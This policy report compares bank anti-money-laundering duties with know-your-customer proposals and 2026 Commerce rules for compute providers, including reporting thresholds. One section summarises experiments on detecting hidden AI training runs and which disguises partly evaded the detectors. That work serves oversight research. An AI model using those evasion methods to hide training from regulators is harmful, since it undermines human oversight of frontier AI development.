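# Lessons from Bank Anti-Money-Laundering Rules for the Oversight of Compute Providers

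## Bank rules against money laundering and their first copies for compute

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are laws that require banks and other financial firms to help the state detect and block the proceeds of crime and the funding of terrorism. Banks must identify their customers, monitor their accounts, and report suspected crime to the government. US officials since 2021, and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, have tried to extend similar duties to compute providers, which are firms that rent out computing power, such as cloud companies and data-center operators. AI developers need a lot of computing power, and governments have started to care who rents it.

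### What a bank has to do

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look legally earned. A drug dealer cannot easily buy a house with a suitcase of cash, so the dealer deposits it in a bank a little at a time, perhaps disguised as a restaurant's takings. The money then moves between accounts and companies, often across borders, until its origin is hard to trace, and it returns to the dealer as a loan or a dividend. Terrorist financing can instead move legally earned money toward a crime, but it uses the same kinds of accounts.

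Police seldom see the middle stages of money laundering, but banks handle every transfer, hold their customers' documents and can refuse the business. Banks have little reason of their own to look closely, because launderers pay fees like other customers. The law therefore requires banks to do part of the detection work at their own expense and punishes them for neglecting it.

A bank's anti-money-laundering work starts with know your customer (KYC), the duty to establish who a customer is and what the bank can expect it to do, both before and while serving it. When a trading company asks for an account, the bank first identifies the company by collecting its name, address and registration number and checking them against documents or a public registry. Then it looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, because the company may be a shell owned only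 by another company. Next it rates the customer's risk. A local bakery gets routine checks, while a firm that moves money for clients near a war zone gets harder questions, known as enhanced due diligence.

The bank then monitors the account for activity it wouldn't expect from that customer. If the bakery starts to receive six-figure transfers from abroad, the bank has to ask why. If it suspects crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the government and is not allowed to tell the customer. It reports large cash transactions separately, whether or not they are suspicious. The bank also keeps its records for years so that an investigator can later reconstruct who did what. Each step depends on the one before it, so a bank that has the wrong owner on file will misjudge the customer's risk and then watch for the wrong things.

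In the United States, these duties rest on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, which limited bank secrecy by requiring banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. In 1989, the Group of Seven rich democracies set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, now 40 recommendations, and grades countries on them. FATF cannot legislate, so each member has to write the standards into its own law. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act made customer identification programs compulsory and extended the system to cover terrorism as well as crime. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 added a national registry of company owners and better rewards for whistleblowers.

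FinCEN, the Treasury bureau at the center of this system, writes BSA rules, receives the reports and can fine firms. It is the American financial intelligence unit, a national body that receives and analyzes reports from financial firms. The system is changing, which matters to anyone copying it. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed new customer due diligence requirements. The FDIC (2026), a federal bank supervisor, welcomed the proposal for giving banks "greater flexibility" to concentrate on the worst threats. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law-firm alert, describes three key changes to how banks collect owners' details, including how often they must do so.

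### Why governments care who rents computing power

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together, often for months. Most developers do not own that many, so they rent them, usually through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer runs its own software on a provider's servers and pays for the time. The provider knows how many chips the customer has, how long it has had them and who pays the bill. It is therefore in roughly the same position as a bank, between the state and a customer the state cannot see.

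The United States worries most about China. It has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, but for years it did not restrict renting the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The Bureau concluded that those controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not lawfully import a chip could therefore use the same chip in a third country over a network.

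Some apparently did so at scale. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Concern about chips quickly became concern about customers in Malaysia, which is now advising data-center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on US blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

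The first official know-your-customer plan for the cloud grew out of an earlier concern about hackers. A hacking group can rent American servers, attack from them and quickly switch to others, often through a foreign reseller that never asked for a name. AI safety was a further motive, because a government can learn a good deal from the largest computing bills about who is building the most powerful models and which of them might help someone make a biological weapon or run an automated cyberattack.

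### Egan and Heim's proposal

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, designed a scheme based on these motives and openly modeled it on banking rules. Microsoft had already called for a similar scheme. At the time, no law required American cloud companies to verify their customers before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

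Egan and Heim began by arguing against a simpler policy, a bill in Congress to stop Chinese customers from using controlled chips through the cloud at all. They thought a blanket ban would make American providers lose market share and push China toward its own chips or other suppliers. They also thought it would give up the form of access that a government can best control, provided that somebody knows who the customer is. A provider can cut off a rented chip at any moment and always knows how much the customer is using, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has left the country, and its new owner can pool it with others for any purpose.

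The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation, counted in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can multiply the hours by the chip's rated speed to find the most FLOP a customer could have used, without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost $50 million to train by an estimate they cite. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold. The government would then lower it if developers learned to get more from less computing, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

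Above the line, the duties follow the bank's chain closely:

| Duty of a bank | Egan and Heim's counterpart for a compute provider |
|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Collect company name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number, and check them against government registries |
| Find its owners | Collect name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number for key personnel and all beneficial owners |
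| Rate its risk | Compare the customer with a "high-risk" profile: presence on a sanctions or export blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or an order far beyond what leading models need |
| Monitor it | Watch chip-hours, contract changes and the kind of cluster in use, and ask whether they fit the stated purpose |
| Report | Tell the government about customers who match the profile |
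| Keep records | Record each decision to provide or deny computing above the threshold |

The fifth row differs from banking in a way that is easy to miss. A bank files a SAR on its own suspicion, and nobody gives it a complete list of what to suspect. Egan and Heim would have the government write the profile and the provider look for matches. This requires less judgment from a firm with no experience of detecting crime, but the reports can be only as good as the profile. The provider would still need to use considerable judgment on a few of the listed signs, such as unclear funding.

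A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, drawing on FinCEN and on the agencies for export controls and technical standards. It could order a provider to pause or stop service, and it would impose penalties. Regulators barely enforced the BSA's reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston set off a sharp rise in reports. Citing this history, Egan and Heim wanted Commerce to show early that it would punish deliberate neglect, and to consider paying whistleblowers. They also hoped for an intergovernmental body modeled on FATF.

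They expected the cost to stay low because few customers would cross the threshold. They argued that most customers use trivial amounts of computing, a few use enormous amounts, and hardly any are near the threshold. Orders large enough to cross it usually go through a sales team anyway, and the chips are scarce enough that buyers have to ask in advance. For the remaining cases, the provider would set warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would end its access.

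This design has not been tested, and Egan and Heim acknowledge several gaps. A dangerous model can be small, and a specialized biological model would fall below the threshold. The paper focuses on training and sets aside the computing that runs a finished model for its users. A provider can ask what the computing is for but often cannot verify the answer, partly because some cloud products make it technically impossible for the provider to see what a customer is running. A determined customer could split a project among several providers or hide behind a shell company.

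Under the 2023 design, compute providers could hope for some help against shell companies from the US registry of company owners, which was due to open in January 2024. The present administration has since eliminated most US beneficial-ownership reporting, as Sanneh (2026) notes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*. A provider that followed the design today would have to find the owners largely by itself.

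### What Commerce has written, and whom it binds

The Commerce Department has produced three texts that provide for screening customers of computing power. One is a nonbinding proposal from 2024. The other two, from 2026, are in force, but they work through export licenses and don't create a general duty for cloud companies to identify their customers.

The 2024 proposal has the longest history, beginning on January 19, 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, when he ordered Commerce to draft rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added a requirement to report the training of large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two. It would have required every American IaaS provider to run a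 customer identification program for its foreign customers and to make its foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity.

The trigger for that report was "knowledge", a term that recurs in export law. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, another law-firm alert, explains that the term covers awareness of a high probability as well as actual knowledge, and that officials can infer it from willful blindness. A provider therefore could not avoid the duty to report by deliberately not asking questions.

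The proposal would also have been stricter than Egan and Heim's, letting Commerce bar or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in an entire foreign jurisdiction, once it found a pattern of malicious use. The PATRIOT Act gives the Treasury a similar power over foreign banks. Egan and Heim would have examined a few very large customers, whether American or foreign, whereas Commerce would have examined only foreign customers but identified all of them, even someone renting a single server. A provider could have won an exemption from identifying them by running an approved program against abuse.

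This would have changed ordinary practice substantially. When Commerce first asked for views, in September 2021, companies said that providers had no common set of data they collected from new customers, though they typically took an email address and a means of payment. Commerce received 21 comments. Some commenters predicted that capable hackers would get past any identity check, and others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

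Commerce accepted comments on the 2024 proposal until April 29 of that year. As of early December 2026, it appears to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal. President Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. Commerce could in principle still finish the customer-identification part, because it is based on an order Trump himself issued in 2021.

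The first KYC condition to take effect came, unexpectedly, with a relaxation of the export controls on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. The policy covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. A chip's total processing performance (TPP), its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, must be below 21,000, and there is a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

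In return, the exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers receive, and that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from accessing the chips remotely. The application must describe those procedures and list any remote users who are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places. A data center in China therefore screens its customers for the United States, and the exporter vouches for the screening. Commerce has committed to routinely checking relevant parts of the certifications. The KYC condition binds only those who apply for this treatment and, through them, the data centers that receive the chips.

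Ten months later, Commerce closed much of the gap left by its 2009 opinion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), here called the November 2026 remote-access rule, requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center when the sender has "knowledge" that they will be used to provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A numerical threshold defines what volume is significant. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because a recent executive order changed the official vocabulary. Software that recommends products or posts to shoppers and social-media users is exempt. A separate part of the rule requires licenses for chips bound for five countries where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion.

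The Commerce rule covers data centers "wherever located" and applies based on where the customer, or the customer's ultimate parent, has its headquarters. Press accounts sometimes get this wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes restrictions on data centers located in the embargoed countries. Because the rule depends on the customer's headquarters, it can apply to a data center in Johor, and it needs something like KYC to work. Commerce therefore demands "robust due diligence" from data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories, which have to find out whether anyone from the countries concerned owns or controls a customer, even indirectly.

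A data center's owner or operator also needs a license if the center begins to provide significant computing power to such a company after the chips are delivered. Centers that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to obtain one, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also a law firm's reading, calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of such earlier arrangements contestable.

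Commerce issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, so it took effect without the usual prior round of public comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, and details may change. Unusually, Commerce's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. FinCEN is part of the Treasury, so the due-diligence language may have been taken directly from the bank rules. Commerce has not said so, and the reasons it gives are about national security: weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

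The November rule covers more customers than Egan and Heim proposed, but it applies in far fewer situations. They would have required licenses for large amounts of computing only when the customer was on the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist, and expressly declined to go further. The rule covers every company based in the countries concerned, listed or not, except for exempt uses. But it applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover a data center in the United States that bought its chips domestically. An operator in Malaysia therefore now has to investigate who owns its larger customers, while an American cloud company that rents out the same chips from Virginia must avoid customers under sanctions, as every American firm must, but otherwise has no general legal duty to find out who its customers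 are.

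## Judging whether compute providers can do a bank's job

Before requiring cloud companies to check their customers, policymakers have to decide whether cloud companies are suited to the job. Governments already use other private firms as checkpoints. Airlines verify their passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and some countries make telecoms companies keep records of their customers' activity. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) cite both examples in *Governing Through the Cloud* to argue that compute providers should take on a similar role.

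A firm can serve as a checkpoint only if four conditions hold. Most of the activity must pass through the firm, and the firm must be able to see the facts that matter. The law must define what is forbidden clearly enough for the firm to recognize it. Finally, customers the firm turns away must have few other places to go.

Banks meet these conditions imperfectly. Cash bypasses banks, and so does cryptocurrency that people hold themselves. But it is hard to spend a large sum without involving a bank at some point, and every bank in a country has the same duties. Compute providers meet the conditions better than banks in some respects and much worse in others.

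### Developers that own their chips

The worst mismatch with banking is that some of the biggest users of computing power have no outside provider. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at, or in partnership with, the "hyperscalers", the few companies that run very large data centers, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta supplied its computing mainly to itself.

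Heim and colleagues wanted to include these companies anyway, so that a developer could not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. Egan and Heim left the question open and thought the president would probably have to grant Commerce new authority to cover in-house use.

Even with that authority, the duty would be different for a developer that uses its own computers, because it has no outside customer to identify and little reason to report itself. A government could still require record-keeping and self-reporting and audit both, but there would be no outside firm with its own records and its own penalties to fear. Rules for in-house computing therefore have to bind the developer directly and include a way to check compliance without relying on the developer's word.

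### What a provider can see

When a customer sends money, its bank sees who pays, who receives, how much, and often what for. Heim and colleagues worked out what a compute provider sees, using privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. They sorted the information into five layers:

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
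| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster (a group of linked machines) | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing how the work runs, which probably slows it down |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | As for the cluster |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

A compute provider's most reliable information is how much compute a customer used, because its own meters record it. The customer's name is among the least reliable, since customers who sign up online enter it themselves. When a bank handles a payment, the other party's bank often holds a second record of it, but a computing job has no second party, so there are no outside records to check the provider's against.

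Confidential computing further limits what a provider can see. The customer's code and data run inside a sealed part of the processor, encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. This permanently hides the workload layer from the provider, but not the number of chips or the hours of use. Heim and colleagues thought the technique might eventually help a regulator, because sealed hardware could in principle prove one fact about a job, such as the type of data used for training, without revealing anything else. That would take further technical work.

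Industry groups commenting on Commerce's 2024 proposal said that providers can see even less. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, said that providers cannot monitor workloads and so cannot know when a customer is training a model. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on Bureau of Industry and Security* gives a commercial reason for this, saying that customers would not keep extremely sensitive data with a provider that could look at it. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, listed only three things a provider can normally see: the amount of computing, the type of chip and the period of use.

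The dispute is about the middle layers, since nobody in it thinks providers can read their customers' code. The firms Heim and colleagues interviewed, large and small, often already collected cluster and machine data to make their services run better. The Coalition speaks mostly for small and medium-sized companies, many of which rent out no AI hardware, and this probably explains much of the disagreement.

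### Telling training from inference

Egan and Heim's scheme and the reporting duty in the 2024 proposal both concern training, the stage at which a model learns from data. But inference, which is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer questions, can also keep thousands of chips busy, so a provider can't tell from a large bill which one the customer is doing.

A provider can use a customer's bill as a first filter. A customer without enough chips, fast enough links between them and enough time cannot have trained a leading model, so the provider can ignore it. For the remaining customers, Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to show steady chip use, regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic with the internet. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain that data centers put on power networks, similarly reports that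 training holds thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the load from inference varies at random.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects numerical precision as a reliable way to tell training from inference. Training was thought to need higher precision, but developers have trained large models at low precision.

In 2024 the best published evidence came from a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Software trained on it distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when each error could send an innocent customer's name to a regulator. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were reportable, software that misclassified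 5 percent of the reportable jobs and 5 percent of the rest would catch nine or ten and wrongly flag about 50.

Three experiments from 2026 are more informative, partly because they also test attempts to cheat. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips produce anyway, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and about 3 percent false alarms. They then went through five rounds of inventing disguises for training runs and retraining the software. Against the hardest disguises, when the software had not seen them before, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

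These readings come from the machine itself. A cloud customer does not control the underlying hardware, so the provider can mostly trust the readings. A company that owns its chips controls everything and could replay old readings while a hidden job runs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped an outside probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of current measurements, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. Training was easiest to recognize during the step that updates the model, because the chip is then waiting on its memory and draws power differently. They tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The hardest to catch mixed small updates to part of the model into a stream of decoy inference. A detector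 not trained on this disguise caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule aimed at the update step.

A regulator is unlikely to get a probe onto every chip, but it might be able to meter the building's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates this case. During training, chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the whole building's power use rises and falls with them. The timing drifts as machines slow down or heat up, so the method tracks these changes. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute samples, with 1 percent false alarms.

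Of eight ways to disguise training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked against the method. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73 percent of the samples, but monitoring for a full day still exposed at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result, which would be a noticeable expense for a developer already spending tens of millions of dollars.

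None of these tests covered a large cluster in commercial use, and a building-level meter detects a rhythm in power use that other kinds of work can share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modeling as heavy jobs that power data alone cannot separate from AI training. Still, the evidence is good enough to expect that a willing provider could usually recognize a large training run on its own machines, though it could not tell what the model was for.

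### What a provider would be looking for

Money laundering involves the proceeds of a crime, and US law lists which crimes count, including drug trafficking, fraud and bribery. A bank rarely sees the crime itself, but it knows what it is looking for and has learned from past cases what a drug ring's accounts tend to look like.

AI training is mostly lawful, and no comparable list exists. The 2024 proposal would have required reports on models useful for malicious cyber activity, but Commerce left the technical conditions for later. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that almost any model could help a criminal in some way, even by generating phone numbers to dial. A cautious provider would have had to report every foreign customer who used any AI model. The Coalition added that infrastructure companies have few staff who could judge what a model can do. Both objections seem right,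 and better monitoring would not answer them, because a provider that recognized every training run would still not know which ones to report.

The November 2026 remote-access rule mostly spares operators from judging what customers do with the chips, because it depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million TPP in aggregate, which is about 570 chips with a TPP of 21,000 each. Data centers that are networked to work as one count together. An operator can check this with a customer file and an inventory, much as a bank checks names against a sanctions list. But the exemption for recommendation software requires somebody to establish that the customer really is using the chips to recommend products, and the operator will presumably start by asking the customer.

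### How easily a customer can go elsewhere

A launderer whom one bank turns away faces the same questions at the next, but a compute customer who is turned away may find that the next provider asks nothing. Voci told the Commerce Department that foreign providers generally do not verify identity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer can also divide its work among several providers or countries.

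The industry groups doubted that identity checks would stop a capable opponent even in the United States. According to the US-China Business Council, such actors can easily supply valid company details. Voci added that state-backed hackers often take over a legitimate customer's account, so the provider's records show an innocent American. Intruders also move quickly, taking an average of 62 minutes in 2023 to spread beyond the first machine they broke into, according to figures Voci quotes from the security firm CrowdStrike. In September 2023, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had also found that identity checks were unlikely to reduce hackers' abuse of American servers.

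These arguments are persuasive about hackers, who need a few servers for a short time. They are much weaker about anyone training a leading model, who needs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Such a customer cannot switch providers every hour or hide its bill in a stolen account. Egan and Heim noted that developers strongly prefer one large cluster to scattered machines, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The 2024 proposal covered both kinds of customer with a single rule. The Chamber asked Commerce to split it, which would also suit people who favor oversight of AI.

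Large AI customers are in some ways easier to oversee than bank customers, because there are few of them and few data centers can serve them. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run by 2023 standards. American technology companies owned most of these data centers, and only a minority held AI chips. A data center is also a building with a power supply, which inspectors can visit.

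This concentration disappears if the rule covers too many firms. Commerce's low estimate was that the 2024 proposal would cover 25 providers, but the Coalition pointed to a census category of more than 17,000 firms that fitted the definition better.

Compute providers also have more time to act than banks do. A bank often learns that a payment was suspicious after the money has gone, whereas a training run lasts long enough for the provider to notice it, ask about it and stop it partway. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, since providers already do it, but found that shutting down only one model in the account would require seeing the customer's code. Even after losing access, a developer that has saved a copy of its partly trained model can resume training elsewhere.

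### Whether the comparison with banks holds

Egan and Heim thought these advantages justified borrowing from the rules for banks. Microsoft had supported a similar scheme in its 2023 policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, and they saw this as goodwill that the government could use. They also wanted outside experts involved so that the regulator would not depend on the companies it regulates.

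Voci rejected the comparison outright because banks cooperate through international agreements and shared standards for verifying identity, and cloud companies have nothing of the kind. Banks also lacked these when their duties began. American banks worked under the Bank Secrecy Act for almost two decades before FATF existed to set international standards. The lack of a common standard is a reason to expect customers to leave for less demanding countries, but it does not show that the duties cannot work within one country.

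Costs aside, the two camps were closer than their language suggests. Voci proposed that reporting, if required, should apply to foreign customers who use a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 FLOP, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. That is close to the kind of threshold Egan and Heim wanted. The Coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on a customer's own certification of what it was training. Heim and colleagues would also have providers collect such declarations, but then check them against cluster and machine data and follow up on mismatches. Without that check, a certification would stop only customers unwilling to lie. Banks similarly compare an account's activity with what the customer said it would be.

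A workable rule would therefore rest on identity and quantity, and leave judgments about a model's purpose to the government. For outside customers who rent on a large scale, the bank's duties carry over as follows:

| Duty of a bank | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Fully | Large orders usually go through a sales team, which can ask for documents |
| Find the beneficial owners | Partly | Shell companies hide owners from providers just as they do from banks |
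| Rate the customer's risk | Partly | Ownership, funding and order size are usable signs, but there are few past cases to learn from |
| Monitor activity | Partly | The provider can measure quantity exactly and can probably recognize training, but cannot see its purpose |
| Report large transactions, suspicious or not | Fully | The provider already meters chip-hours |
| Report suspected crime | Partly | A provider can report false identities or work that does not match a declaration, but no list of crimes defines a suspicious model |
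| Send the payer's and payee's identities with a transfer | Not at all | A computing job has no payee |
| Keep records | Fully | Providers already keep most of them for billing |
| Refuse or end service | Fully | The provider can stop a job while it is running |
| Any of these duties, when the developer owns its chips | Not at all | No independent firm stands between the developer and the state |

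## Setting the reporting threshold

A rule that depends on how much computing a customer uses needs a threshold, and American banks have worked with a threshold for reporting cash transactions for more than fifty years. When a customer's cash deposits or withdrawals exceed $10,000 in a day, the bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR), even if it knows the customer well and suspects nothing. The report identifies the person who handled the cash and, if different, the person or business the cash was for.

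### How $10,000 became permanent

In the Bank Secrecy Act, Congress asked for reports that would be highly useful to investigators but left the Treasury to choose the dollar threshold. The Treasury first proposed $5,000, then settled on $10,000 in 1972. The reason for that choice seems to be lost. *Deconstructing the Currency Transaction Report* (2020), a history published by the compliance software maker Verafin, recounts that when its author looked for the reason, the Treasury suggested asking the National Archives, which referred the author back to the Treasury.

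Many banks ignored the reporting duty until February 1985, when the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transactions with foreign banks. The $500,000 fine was about 0.04 percent of that sum, but it alarmed other banks into reporting. Egan and Heim note that customers also became more evasive.

The Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, put the 2023 equivalent of the 1972 figure at about $72,880. If prices have risen by about 3 percent a year since then, the equivalent at the end of 2026 is roughly $80,000. The threshold now catches people who pay cash for a used car, though it once corresponded to the price of two new ones.

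Financial firms filed more than 15 million CTRs in 2006, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008), and an average of about 18 million a year in fiscal years 2019 to 2023. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Even doubling the threshold would have reduced banks' CTRs by 65 percent in 2018, according to a FinCEN estimate that GAO reported in 2020.

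### What investigators do with the reports

From 2014 to 2023, police and other agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4 percent of the CTRs filed in those years. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. When GAO included most of those systems, it found that agencies accessed about 4 million CTRs in fiscal year 2023, less than 3 percent of those filed over the previous ten years. These are rough measures of use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports with one click and read none of them, or learn something from a page of search results without opening a report.

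Currency transaction reports (CTRs) are still useful to investigators. In the Government Accountability Office's survey, an estimated 96 percent of agencies with direct access had used CTRs since 2021, and 91 percent called them important to investigations or prosecutions. Investigators mostly search them for names they already have. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), among the few who track how many cases start from CTRs, counted only about 35 new ones a year. An estimated 64 percent of agencies could have worked about as efficiently from suspicious activity reports (SARs).

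Officials made a better case for CTRs by pointing to what criminals do to avoid them. People with a lot of illegal cash change their behavior to avoid the threshold, and the change can itself look suspicious to a bank. Firms flagged suspected avoidance in their SARs more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023. Counting opened CTRs does not measure this benefit. But a higher threshold would probably preserve much of it, since someone with a million dollars in cash would also have to work around an $80,000 threshold.

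Congress tried to reduce the number of reports through exemptions, which the Treasury introduced in 1997 and 1998 for some low-risk customers. Large banks told GAO that claiming an exemption took more time and carried more legal risk than filing the reports. Small banks said few of their business customers qualified.

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 ordered the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022. The Treasury still had not finished in July 2024, and FinCEN officials cited competing priorities. Several bills in Congress would raise the threshold. The STREAMLINE Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would set it at $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. None of these bills appears to have become law, and FinCEN was still using $10,000 in September 2026.

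### Punishing people who stay below the line

The 1972 rule applied to each transaction separately, so two deposits of $9,000 on the same day did not require a report. Splitting an activity to stay under a reporting threshold is called structuring. Congress made it a crime in 1986 (now 31 U.S.C. § 5324). (Egan and Heim incorrectly date the offense to the PATRIOT Act of 2001.) In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up each person's cash transactions for the day.

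Structuring is an unusual offense because the money can be legal. A person commits it by arranging transactions to prevent a report, whatever the report would have shown. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), which involved a gambler who had split up the cash he was using to pay a casino debt, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, since people can have innocent reasons for avoiding a report. Congress removed that requirement within the year. Prosecutors now have to show that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant to avoid it, but not that the defendant knew this was a crime.

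This made it easier to pursue launderers, but also shopkeepers whose money was legal. Under civil forfeiture, the government can take structured money without convicting anyone. In 2013 the IRS took nearly $33,000 from the owner of a cash-only restaurant in Iowa who had kept her deposits under $10,000. It never charged her and eventually returned the money. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reviewed a sample of structuring seizures. The money was legal in about nine out of ten cases where its source could be established. The IRS had by then largely stopped making such seizures, and in 2019 Congress limited them.

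A low threshold makes this problem worse, because more honest people have sums near it and a reason to avoid the paperwork. Companies that rent computing power will also have innocent reasons to stay under a threshold, such as saving money by training a smaller model or avoiding a month of compliance checks. Punishing them for this would repeat the IRS's mistake. It would be safer to penalize false statements and deliberate concealment of the customer's identity, and to deal with ordinary splitting by adding the pieces together.

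### Lower thresholds in named places

FinCEN can also lower the threshold temporarily through a geographic targeting order, which imposes extra reporting on certain businesses in a named area. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transfer shops, in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It later raised the threshold to $1,000.

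The current order dates from September 2, 2026, and covers cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a law-firm newsletter, reports that FinCEN removed the Californian and Arizonan counties that the previous order had covered. In Texas and New Mexico, the order now applies only in certain zip codes, while the previous one applied to entire counties. The order expires on March 1, 2027. The law limits each order to 180 days, so FinCEN has to decide twice a year whether to renew it and which areas to cover.

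GAO's figures give some support to singling out money services businesses. In 2023, agencies other than the FBI accessed nearly 10 percent of the CTRs these businesses had filed since 2019, compared with less than 3 percent of those filed by banks and credit unions. But the figures cover transactions above $10,000 nationwide, and do not show that reports on $1,000 transactions are worth collecting.

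### Counting operations or counting machines

A compute threshold can measure how much computation a customer has done or how fast the hardware available to it can run. Egan and Heim use the amount of computation, measured in total FLOP. The November 2026 remote-access rule uses the speed of installed hardware, with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Commerce had a practical reason to prefer speed, because exporters need a license before the chips ship, when no one has run anything on them yet.

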